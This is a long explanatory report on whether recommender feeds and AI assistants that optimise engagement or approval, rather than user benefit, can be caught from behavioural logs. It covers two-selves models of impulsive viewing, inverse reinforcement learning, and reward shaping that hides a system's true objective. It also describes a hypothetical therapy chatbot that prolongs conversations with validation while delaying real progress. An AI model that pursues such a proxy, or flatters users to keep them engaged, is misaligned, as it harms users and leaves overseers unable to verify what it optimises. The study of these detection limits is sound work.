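# Whether proxy-reward misalignment in human-centred AI can be detected from observed behaviour alone

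## What does it mean for a system to serve a proxy, and what can an observer see?

A proxy reward is a measurable quantity that a company trains an AI system to increase in place of the thing its designers or users care about. Video feeds learn from clicks and minutes watched, and chat assistants learn partly from users' approval. These signals are easy to collect, but nobody has a ready measure of whether the user was better off. Proxy-reward misalignment occurs when the proxy increases but the benefit to users does not. An observer outside the company can usually see only behaviour, meaning what the system showed or said and what people did next. The question is whether that record is enough to distinguish a system that serves its users from one that serves the proxy.

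If people watch a short-video feed for 40 minutes after 10 p.m. in January and 55 minutes by March, anyone with the company's engagement log can confirm that evening sessions grew. The log records who saw each video, when, for how many seconds, and whether they liked or shared it, but not whether they were glad of the extra 15 minutes or regretted them.

Something similar happened on one of China's largest short-video platforms in spring 2022. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to go to bed. The platform randomly picked 10% of its registered users and, between 1 and 5 a.m., added a small bonus to the ranking score of those clips until one had appeared in the user's feed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks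 after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think that the feed had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that when those users responded to the reminders, the algorithm showed them more of it.

They describe this as a correction that brought the feed closer to what users really preferred, but they also write that it reinforced "the very engagement loops the campaign aimed to mitigate". The same numbers fit both descriptions. The study's main outcomes are hours on the app, hours between 1 and 5 a.m., hours of video and live streams, and the mix of content, and none of these measures sleep or regret. A regulator might well read the rise as a sign of compulsion rather than preference. The European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), counted the time minors spend on the app at night among the indicators of compulsive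 use. TikTok called those findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

### Why human-centred systems learn from proxies

Human-centred AI is a design approach that puts people's values, needs and control ahead of raw technical performance. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) traces its first systematic frameworks to Ben Shneiderman and Wei Xu. The idea also appears in Recital 6 of the EU AI Act, *Human-centric technology*, which gives AI "the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". People agree less on the details. In *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, Pyae (2025) reduced 81 definitions to 26 attributes and asked 120 practitioners to rate each from 1 to 7. "Human values" scored highest at 5.91. "User needs" scored 5.47 and "human well-being"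 scored 5.34, though ratings for well-being varied more.

Engineers can't train a system directly on a user's need, meaning what the user would want from the system on reflection, because no app records it. Researchers have to approximate it with surveys, later ratings or some other stand-in, each with its own errors. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models optimised for well-being, proposes asking people again days or weeks after a conversation, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, whereas an app can record a click within a second at no cost.

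The Chinese platform also has a financial incentive to increase use, because its income from advertising, commissions on gifts to live-streamers and sales grows with use. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) treats engagement (recorded use of any kind, such as clicks, watch time or messages sent) as the common proxy in systems that interact with people, and notes that the same mathematics applies to a language model that maximises human approval.

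Platforms have tried to improve on clicks as a measure. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), many moved to optimising "long-term value", but they mostly measure it by whether users keep coming back, which is another proxy, though perhaps a better one. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, says in passing that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. That is a reasonable assumption for a monthly subscription that people can cancel, but it is still an assumption. The study models what people choose to watch, and people also stay with services out of habit.

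### Predicting behaviour and serving goals

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) explains how a feed can do its job well and still fail its users. It defines "functional misalignment" as a systematic mismatch between what engineers optimise feed algorithms to do, which is predict observable behaviour, and the human goals behind the predictions. The misalignment is "functional" because the system works as designed, and it can arise without anyone intending harm.

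Lerman proposes three mechanisms. First, quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so an algorithm that learns from behaviour learns mostly from reactions. (*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) formally models this split between impulse and reflection.) Second, what the feed shows affects what people do, and their actions become new training data, so small early differences grow. Third, across millions of users, a preference for whatever provokes anger or envy adds up to collective effects such as polarisation, which an observer would not see in any single person's log.

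The paper makes an argument but presents no new data, and Lerman notes that the causal effect of social media on mental health remains in dispute. Her premise that reactions dominate the logs also can't be confirmed from the logs, since impulsive and considered views are recorded in the same way. But if she is right, an observer who looks for malfunction will find none. More click data or better prediction would not solve this, because a feed can predict engagement perfectly and be no use to anyone. Disclosure would not correct the misalignment either, as Lerman points out ("A fully transparent engagement-maximizing algorithm remains a misaligned one"), but it would help a great deal in detecting it.

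Her definition combines predicting engagement with pursuing it, which an observer should treat separately. A prediction becomes an objective when the system uses it to rank content. On the platform that Luo and colleagues studied, software predicts how long a user will watch each candidate video and whether they will like or share it. It then combines these predictions using weights that reflect the company's business goals, and serves the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores. The objective is defined by those weights, which an engagement log does not contain.

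### The terms of the inference

Working back from choices to weights is an old kind of problem with a fairly exact vocabulary. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each situation. For a user who has just watched three cooking clips at 11 p.m., the feed's policy might be to show a fourth with probability 0.7 and a comedy sketch with probability 0.3. A *reward function* R(s, a, s′) is a numerical score for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. For the feed it might be the minutes a person spends on the clip. Rewards add up over time, with later ones counting for less:

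G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

If γ is close to 1, a feed that maximises G may give up a minute tonight for ten minutes tomorrow.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. For example, an analyst might use a million of the feed's choices between cooking and comedy to infer whether its score counts minutes, likes or something else. To do this, the analyst must assume how a reward function turns into behaviour. Skalse and Abate call this assumption a behavioural model; it is also called a *planner*. One planner is that the feed always shows the clip with the highest score, and another is that it usually does, with some random exploration. The same log can yield different rewards under these two planners.

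In econometrics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the model and unlimited data of the available kind would together determine it uniquely (Lewbel, 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). We can identify the share of cooking clips in the feed at 11 p.m. from the log, but perhaps not the reason for that share. If not, a longer log would not help. Lewbel adds that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment.

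Identification fails when two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they imply the same probability distribution over the data (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008). A feed that maximises minutes watched is equivalent to one that maximises seconds, which is harmless. It is also equivalent to one that maximises satisfaction if people always watch the most satisfying clip longest, and this is a problem because the two goals differ. Reward inference has further limits. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that even perfect knowledge of a policy does not fully determine the reward.

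### Three explanations of a longer evening

An observer of the lengthening sessions must distinguish three hypotheses. A *need-serving* feed pursues user need and measures it well. A *proxy-serving* feed pursues engagement. A *mistaken* feed pursues need but measures engagement as if it were need, perhaps because its engineers, in good faith, estimated satisfaction from minutes watched. Here, a feed "pursues" a goal if its choices are the ones that would raise its score on that goal, given the estimates it works from, which doesn't imply that the feed wants anything.

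Suppose the feed can show one of two clips at each of two moments, and someone could give each clip a need score.

| Moment | Clip | Minutes watched | Need score | Feeds that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 p.m. | Cooking lesson | 12 | 8 | All three |
| 7 p.m. | Comedy sketch | 5 | 4 | None |
| 1 a.m. | Next episode of a serial | 30 | 1 | Proxy-serving, mistaken |
| 1 a.m. | Reminder to sleep | 1 | 6 | Need-serving |

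At 7 p.m. every feed makes the same choice, so observing more early evenings would not distinguish them. At 1 a.m. the need-serving feed chooses differently from the others. But an observer with only the log sees minutes and no need scores, so cannot know that 1 a.m. is when serving need leads to a different choice. The proxy-serving and mistaken feeds make the same choice at both times, and will continue to as long as the mistaken feed's estimate of need ranks clips in the same order as minutes do.

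The difference between a mistaken feed and a proxy-serving one affects what to do next, even if the user is awake at 1 a.m. either way. A company with a mistaken feed needs a better measure of need and has good reason to install one, while a company with a proxy-serving feed may already have that measure and not use it. Real feeds are probably mixtures, since their scores combine several predictions, but even the pure cases are hard to tell apart.

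### Four grades of evidence

What an observer can detect depends on the evidence available, which comes in roughly four grades. The weakest is the passive log, which records what the feed showed and what people did while nobody deliberately changed anything. Its weakness is the kind of data it holds, not the amount, since a typical user of the Chinese platform gets about 400 videos a day and watches some 120 of them for five seconds or more. People can respond only to what they see, so, as Luo and colleagues point out, a feed that underrates someone's taste for a category rarely shows them that category and collects little evidence of the error. An outsider who studies the log lacks the same evidence.

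A better grade of data adds user reports, such as survey answers or ratings given the next morning. These are the first data to measure need directly, though only as well as people remember and admit it. Experiments form another grade, in which the observer changes something the system or the user faces and watches how behaviour responds, as the platform did when it boosted the bedtime clips for a random tenth of its users.

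The remaining grade is inside access, which means access to the code, the training objective, company documents, or the model's internals. Such access can be partial. Luo and colleagues had detailed platform data and a randomised trial, but the platform would not tell them how large the ranking bonus was. People who use AI assistants have much less access. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, observes that they cannot see the developer's training data or evaluation procedures and cannot independently verify that the system operates in their interests.

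Strictly, "behaviour alone" means only passive logs. More loosely, it also includes user reports, experiments and anything else an observer can gather without access to the system's internals.

The largest current case shows how easily the grades are confused. In November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, the Commission's investigators had obtained internal documents and data, run their own tests and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The testing may not have needed it, but because the investigators had internal documents, they were not working from behaviour alone, even on the loose reading.

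*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of a type of content the more a user interacts with it. An observer cannot tell the feed's objective from this pattern alone. A feed designed to serve users' needs would do the same if it treated interaction as a sign of interest, at least until it learnt where interest and need differ. The European Commission's case is instead that TikTok failed to assess and limit the feed's risks, and a harmful pattern may be enough to show that. TikTok can still contest the findings.

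### Two inferences, either of which can fail

To judge whether a feed serves a proxy, an observer has to infer users' needs and the feed's objective from their behaviour. Both are inverse problems, and each requires a planner, meaning a model of how goals produce behaviour, so the observer needs one for users and one for the feed.

Evidence of a system's objective is separate from evidence of harm. If a leaked document proved that the feed maximises minutes watched, it would not follow that users lose anything. They could still do well if minutes watched closely tracked their needs, as the Netflix study presumes retention does. Lange would say that something can still be wrong in that case, because a developer who lets engagement metrics steer an assistant can have a conflict of loyalty, and can breach a duty to users, without any user coming to harm.

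Suppose a good survey establishes that most people regret their late sessions. The feed might be serving a proxy, but it might just as well be making wrong predictions or have nothing better in its catalogue at that hour.

The human planner is probably harder to model correctly than the algorithm's. Skalse and Abate argue that the link between human preferences and human behaviour is too complex for any simple model to capture, so an IRL method applied to people will always rest on a somewhat false assumption. A ranking algorithm that sorts videos by score is closer to the textbook ideal maximiser, although an outsider seldom knows which videos it had to choose from. An observer with only a log also cannot treat the two problems separately, because the feed's policy determines what people get to respond to, and their responses retrain the policy. An error in interpreting the users' behaviour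 therefore leads to an error in interpreting the feed's.

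## Does engagement show whether users got what they needed?

Anyone who infers users' needs from engagement relies on what economists call *revealed preference*, the idea that people like what they choose at least as much as what they could have chosen instead. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest formal version, in which X is at least as good as Y for someone if and only if they choose X from some set of options that also contains Y. People watching a video feed can always close the app. By this reasoning, each further video they watch is evidence that they liked it at least as much as anything else they could have done with the time, and a longer session means a more satisfied user.

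That last step does not follow from the definition alone. A ranking built from choices describes what people pick, and concluding that they are better off for picking it requires a separate premise. In 1937, a year before he gave an early statement of revealed preference, the economist Paul Samuelson disavowed any link between his mathematical notion of utility and "any welfare concept".

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, models what happens when people's choices don't match their preferences. In the model, a platform wants its users to be as well off as possible but sees only how long they stay, so the resulting problems don't come from greed.

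### A user with two selves

The model splits each user into two decision-makers. A reflective self ("system 2" in the paper) looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. An impulsive self ("system 1") reacts to whatever is on the screen. The paper compares this to a bowl of crisps at a party, where the reflective self has a number of crisps in mind, possibly none, and the impulsive self eats the next one. A host who finds the bowl empty can't tell whether the guest wants a refill or would prefer to have the bowl taken away.

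Four quantities describe the content and the user's alternatives.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| v | Value | Average benefit of an item to the reflective self, while it is still interested |
| q | Span | Chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested |
| p | Moreishness | Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to |
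| W | Outside option | What the user would gain by spending the time of one item on something else |

A session has two phases. During the first, the reflective self is still interested. Interest ends with probability 1 − q after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, or five if q is 0.8. Each item adds v and subtracts W, so the phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

Once interest runs out, the user would like to leave but can do so only when the impulsive self lets go. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, and these add up to an average of p/(1 − p) extra items. The user gets nothing from them and gives up W each time. Putting the phases together:

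Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self anticipates what the impulsive one will do, so the user opens the app only if expected utility is at least zero. Otherwise session length and utility are both zero. A user might stay away because the content is dull (v is below W), or because it is good and they know they wouldn't be able to stop.

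If p is zero, revealed preference works reasonably well, because a longer session reflects a longer span of real interest. If p is above zero, a long session can come from either span or moreishness, which have opposite effects on the user. In these terms, Lerman's claim that quick reactions dominate engagement logs roughly means that p is high on most feeds.

### Two kinds of content, one log

Suppose W = 1 and v = 3.5, and compare two kinds of content. This example and the symmetry argument after it are this report's own, based on the paper's model.

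| | Content A | Content B |
|---|---|---|
| Span q | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness p | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Items watched with interest | 5 | 2 |
| Items watched on impulse | 1 | 4 |
| Average session | 6 items | 6 items |
| Expected utility | 12.5 − 1 = 11.5 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

An analyst who trusted revealed preference would assume the user wanted all six items and assign each kind of content 6 × 2.5 = 15 units of utility. That estimate is slightly too high for A and fifteen times too high for B.

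Two logs can share an average and still look different, so one might hope that B's sessions would vary more, or have a longer tail. They don't. The number of items in the first phase is the waiting time for an event with probability 1 − q (interest ending). The number of impulsive items, plus one, is the waiting time for an event with probability 1 − p (the impulse letting go). The two waits are independent, and session length plus one is their sum. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its parts, so swapping p and q leaves the entire distribution of session lengths unchanged, and swapping p and q is exactly what turns A into B. The formula for the chance of a session of n items makes this visible:

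P(n) = (1 − p)(1 − q)(qⁿ − pⁿ)/(q − p)

Swapping p and q changes the sign of both the last bracket and the denominator, so the result stays the same. With either kind of content, 10% of sessions end after one item, 13% after two and 12.9% after three.

Session lengths alone therefore can't distinguish A from B. With a billion sessions, an analyst could work out that the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, but not which is span and which is moreishness. Value is even harder to recover, because v affects session length only through the decision to visit. Users will open A for any v of 1.2 or more. If v were 1.3, A would produce the same sessions but a utility of 0.5, which is lower than B's.

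### What happens when a platform maximises engagement

The paper's Proposition 3.1 concerns a platform that can change only the moreishness of its content. Keep B's span of 0.5 and the same v and W, and raise p from zero:

| Moreishness p | Average session | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.833 (5/6) | 7 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

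Every item added to the average session lowers the user's utility by one unit, because they give up W for it and get nothing back. While utility is still positive, the platform can lengthen sessions by raising p slightly. Engagement therefore peaks where utility reaches zero. The proposition proves this for any starting values at which the user would visit. One step beyond the peak, the reflective self stops opening the app and the session length drops from seven items to none.

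The paper calls this going "cold turkey". An observer tracking session lengths would see them grow steadily and then collapse without warning. Real users have different alternatives to the platform, so they would probably leave a few at a time, which makes participation rates worth logging too.

The same growth in engagement can also occur when users benefit. If the platform had started from the top row and raised span from 0.5 to 0.8, the average session would also have grown from two items to five, but utility would have risen from 5 to 12.5.

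Moreishness isn't always bad either, because content that is hard to put down is often also better. In another of the paper's examples, value rises with moreishness, with v = 3.5 + 2p and span still at 0.5. Utility climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from zero to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions average 10.6 items. More engagement therefore indicates higher utility until p reaches 0.5, and lower utility after that. A platform that kept optimising for session length would pass the best point without noticing, and an outsider with the same data would miss it too.

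Engagement and benefit can also diverge without impulse. Theorem 4.1 shows that when the most engaging content is not the most useful, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. The paper illustrates the second case with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With p = 0, a short tutorial with v = 3.5 and q = 0.5 gives sessions of two items and a utility of 5, while a padded series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 gives sessions of five items and a utility of 2.5.

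AI assistants can have the same problem, because a long chat could come from a user who is benefiting or from one who isn't. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* contrasts a student, who gains from a long conversation with a chatbot, with an engineer who wants a quick answer. It also describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going with validation while delaying real progress.

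*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) separates engagement from utility even for a user with no impulsive self. If X is the combined appeal of the items on offer, the chance that the user picks something is X/(1 + X), and the expected utility is ln(1 + X). The chance can never exceed 1, but utility keeps growing with X, so a click shows that something was good enough but gives little information about how good it was. Suppose a bland recommendation has an appeal of 1 for each of two users, and a niche one has an appeal of 9 for one user and almost none for the other. Users pick the bland one more often (50% of the time versus 45%), but the niche one gives higher average utility (1.15 versus 0.69).

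### When engagement is a good guide

In Theorem 4.2, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show that maximising engagement does users little harm when no content is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value. They call such content "salad", as opposed to junk food.

The theorem puts a number on "little". If moreishness never exceeds α, and value never strays more than β from some typical level v₀, then the utility a user loses when the platform maximises engagement instead of utility is at most

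2β × (average session with the best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α).

With v₀ = 3.5 and a best-case session of six items, the user loses at most 1.6 units out of roughly 15 if α and β are both 0.1. If α is 0.8, the limit on the loss is 15.6, which is as much as the user could have gained, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

This supports using engagement metrics for catalogues that meet both conditions, as a library of recipes might well do. But the conditions concern p and v, which a record of session lengths doesn't contain, so a platform can't use that record to show that its catalogue meets them. It would need other evidence, such as a survey.

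### The inversion problem

The feed is one case of a wider difficulty. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) distinguishes two uses of data about people. In a prediction problem, the goal is to predict behaviour, such as whether someone will click. In an *inversion problem*, the analyst has to infer from behaviour a mental state that the data don't record, such as whether the person will be glad they clicked.

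They illustrate this with a "smart pantry" that tracks what you eat and restocks it. The pantry keeps you supplied with milk. But it also learns that you finish every bag of Doritos, so it replaces the small bags you had chosen to limit yourself with large ones, and you eat far more than you want to. Better prediction would not help, as with the feeds that Lerman describes.

The paper compares behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander can't interpret the time a sound wave takes to return without knowing how sound travels through water, which depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Interpreting behaviour likewise requires a psychological account of how wants turn into actions, which the previous section called a planner. This need is easy to miss because clicks, unlike sonar pings, seem to be interpretable without one.

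The same problem occurs outside feeds. According to research that Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. Software trained to predict what radiologists say will learn the diagnoses they make when tired along with those they make when rested.

The paper's best evidence from a real platform is a 2022 audit of Facebook in the United States. The Feed algorithm, which learns from quick reactions, ranked posts by friends of another race lower, and a second audit in India found the same for friends of another religion. When researchers asked users, they said they valued these posts about as much as posts by friends of their own race or religion. Facebook's friend-suggestion algorithm, which learns from more deliberate choices, did not show the pattern. This supports the claim that automatic behaviour can distort what an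 algorithm learns, but the researchers could establish the gap between the rankings and users' preferences only because they had asked users what they wanted.

Inferring what users need from their behaviour can be useful even when the inference is imperfect. Search engines once treated a click as evidence that a result was relevant. Eye-tracking studies then provided evidence that the click log couldn't, by measuring how much more often people click on results near the top. Ranking algorithms improved once they could correct for position, although they were still far from identifying exactly what searchers wanted.

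### How much depends on the model's assumptions

The exact equivalence of A and B is fragile because it relies on both selves having the same kind of random stopping rule. Under that rule, interest is as likely to end after the fiftieth item as after the first. Most people would find that odd, and *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models engagement on the opposite assumption, that interest depletes as people consume more.

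The paper's appendix covers a version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction γ of the one before. The reflective self then has a definite stopping point, and any session that goes past it continues on impulse. Swapping the parameters no longer produces the same session lengths. The shortest sessions show where the reflective self would have stopped, and the spread beyond them shows how moreish the content is. An analyst who knew that this version was correct could therefore recover p from session lengths alone.

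Utility still could not be inferred from session length. With p = 0.5 and W = 1, content that starts at a value of 1.8 and fades slowly (γ = 0.9) and content that starts at 30 and fades fast (γ = 0.5) both produce sessions of at least five items, averaging six. But by the appendix's formula, the slow-fading content is worth about 2.3 units to the user and the fast-fading content about 53.

The analyst also has to know which version is correct, and session lengths can't show that either. Any log fits a user who has no impulsive self and whose interest lasts exactly as long as each recorded session. If the log that A and B share came from such a user, it would represent 15 units of utility and no regret. To rule this out, the analyst needs evidence about how people's interest behaves, which has to come from psychology or other data.

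The model also assumes that items are independent draws from a fixed pool. Real feeds adapt while the user is watching, and a feed that served more gripping clips to people who lingered would in effect raise p during the session. The paper leaves this for future work. Such adaptation would change the shape of the log, but it would also add another unknown to infer from it.

Platforms record much more than session length, but a richer log is of limited help if it only adds more choices of the same kind. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models which item a user picks instead of how long they stay. Each item has an enrichment score u and a temptation score v, and the user picks the option with the highest value of λu + (1 − λ)v, where λ is the weight they give to enrichment. If λ is 0.5, a documentary that scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation ties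 with a gossip clip that scores 2 and 8. Choices can reveal only the combined score. To separate its two parts, Anwar and colleagues use explicit ratings and assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate than when they choose.

They also stress that a choice depends on what else was available. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. In the two-selves model, this happened because W, the value of the alternatives, had fallen, not because the film had changed. Platforms rarely observe W.

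Some users also try to train the algorithm, which makes their behaviour even harder to interpret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models a user whose reflective self decides whether to engage with each item and whose impulsive self decides for how long. Suppose a tempting video holds her for 30 minutes and a useful one for 10. If the algorithm maximises minutes, she has to turn down the tempting video more than two times in three to make it favour the useful one, even if she would have benefited from watching both. Her log then reflects her effort to train the algorithm as well as her preferences. The paper proves that this works only for users who look far enough ahead, while the rest end up adapting to the algorithm's objective. A button that let users signal disapproval with a little extra effort would make the algorithm much easier to steer, and would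 presumably make the log easier to interpret.

### Is the reflective self the right judge?

B's utility of 1 in the model counts only what the reflective self gets. The four items watched on impulse are treated as a pure loss, however much fun they were at the time. Defining need as what a person would want on reflection makes the same assumption, which not everybody accepts.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and then reconstructing what the person "really" wanted. They argue that this practice treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has offered a psychology of this inner agent. In one of their examples, a field experiment, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy,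 like a Mars bar, when choosing late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry. The time of day is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the choices look inconsistent, but that doesn't show that the workers truly preferred a healthier snack and picked the Mars bar by mistake.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Those tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but there is no equivalent measure for choosing between watching a serial and going to bed early. Asking people doesn't fully solve the problem either, because their judgements of their own happiness also shift with whatever they have just been thinking about.

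In reply, *The econ within or the econ above* defends corrected preferences by appeal to structural rationality, and argues that this account needs no inner rational agent. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, thinks the dispute is stuck because economists use "preference" in two senses without noticing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan concede in a footnote that by preferences they mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and that they don't hope to measure "true preferences (whatever that may even mean)".

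Whose judgement counts affects the size of the gap between A and B, but mostly doesn't change which is better. Suppose impulsive viewing does count, and each item watched that way is worth x to the user. A's utility is then 11.5 + x and B's is 1 + 4x, so B matches A only when x reaches 3.5, the full value of an item watched with interest. Anyone who thinks impulsive viewing is worth less than that should still prefer A.

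The objection is stronger against an observer who has to decide which choices are impulsive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out someone's ideally considered preferences from their actual preferences and circumstances. It adds that paternalism is hard to avoid when others decide which preferences count. For example, a regulator who calls watching the late-night serial compulsive may be relying on a personal dislike of serials.

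### What revealed preference gets right

Revealed preference at least leaves the decision to the person concerned, and it is right much of the time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that automatic behaviour is usually helpful. Someone who skips ten songs and plays the eleventh to the end has probably found a song they like.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated that personalised rankings gave consumers substantially more surplus than a uniform list of bestsellers, although the gains were uneven. Economists usually infer consumer surplus from choices, so the result alone can't settle whether choices reflect welfare. It is still some evidence that ranking by past behaviour gives people something they value.

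The two-selves model keeps a version of revealed preference, because the reflective self still decides whether to open the app. Within the model, people who keep coming back to B are right to do so, since they expect to gain one unit, so their log can't show that they would be better off without the feed. The problem with B is that the same six items could have been worth 11.5. But repeat visits show that people expect to benefit only if they deliberately choose to visit. The paper points out that videos embedded in other apps reach people who never decided to visit. Opening the app out of habit also bypasses the reflective self.

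*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which comes from current work at Netflix, models how better recommendations raise engagement by steering people away from a popular default and towards the title that suits them best. The model gives any recommended title a bonus b, and the rise in engagement comes from people who, without that bonus, would have preferred doing something else to watching even their best title. Whether these viewers are better off depends on what b represents. They are if b is the trouble of searching that a recommendation saves them. But b could instead be the pull of whatever the screen puts in front of them, which is closer to moreishness, and the rise in viewing would look the same.

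## What can inverse reinforcement learning recover about the system's objective?

An observer can also try applying revealed preference to the feed. Each time the feed shows one clip, it passes over others, so its choices might reveal its objective, as a shopper's purchases are supposed to reveal tastes. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) terms, the feed is now the agent, its situation s is all the data it has about the user at that moment, and its action a is the clip it shows.

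Outsiders have to infer the objective from the system's choices, but engineers inside the company may not need to. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that if developers learn a reward function separately from the policy, they can examine it to find out what the system is optimising for.

Suppose at first that the observer knows the feed's policy exactly, which clips it could have shown, and how users respond to each. The limits below apply even then, so collecting more data would not remove them.

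### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the basic result in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed an optimal planner, meaning that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for rewards that depend only on the situation. A reward function R fits the observed policy if and only if, for every action a,

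(P\* − Pₐ)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P\* is a table of the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other under the observed policy. Pₐ is the same table for an agent that always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP\*)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each situation onwards. The inequality therefore requires the policy to lead to situations worth at least as much as those any other action would lead to.

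A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this, because both sides are then zero. If nothing the feed does earns any reward, every choice is equally good, so whatever it does is optimal. Amin and Singh note that further experiments, however many, can't rule out the zero reward either.

Many other rewards satisfy the inequality, since it only requires the observed policy to be optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy outperform its alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single reward, but the result depends on the selection rule as well as on the agent's behaviour.

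If a feed shows cooking 70% of the time, an observer can rule out a zero reward by assuming that the feed chooses with some randomness and picks better options more often. Under that planner, a feed with a zero reward, or any other constant reward, would show all clips equally often. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point to counter the impression that rewards are never identifiable. Other ambiguities remain under this planner.

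### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described the best known of these in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Take any reward function R, and any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation. Then define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The new reward adds the discounted potential of the situation the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the one it leaves. Over a sequence of situations, these terms cancel. The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on entering s₁ and loses γΦ(s₁) one step later when it leaves. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't affect that because s₀ is where it started. The total discounted reward of every course of action therefore shifts by the same amount, which leaves the best course of action unchanged.

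However, the individual rewards can change a great deal. Suppose the user is awake at 1 a.m. and the feed's reward is minutes watched. Another episode of the serial earns 30 and leaves the user awake, while a reminder to sleep earns 1 and ends the session. In this example, γ is 0.9, and the potential is −100 for "awake" and 0 for "asleep".

| | Minutes watched (R) | Shaped version (R′) |
|---|---|---|
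| Reward for one more episode | 30 | 30 − 90 + 100 = 40 |
| Reward for the reminder | 1 | 1 + 0 + 100 = 101 |
| Total from showing episodes indefinitely | 300 | 400 |
| Total from showing the reminder now | 1 | 101 |
| Advantage of episodes | 299 | 299 |

A feed that maximised R′ would show episodes all night, exactly like one that maximised minutes, even though the reminder earns two and a half times as much as an episode. Someone who read only the first two rows of the right-hand column would wrongly conclude that the feed's main objective is sleep.

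*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows how much freedom this leaves. For a planner with some randomness, the paper proves that an observer who knows the policy π can pick any number v(s) as the total value of each situation, and exactly one reward function will fit:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next situation)

Here λ sets how random the planner is. With 1,000 situations and 20 clips to choose from in each, there are 20,000 unknown rewards. Observing the policy gives 19 independent numbers per situation, because the 20 probabilities must add up to one. That makes 19,000 in total, so 1,000 numbers remain free however long the observer watches.

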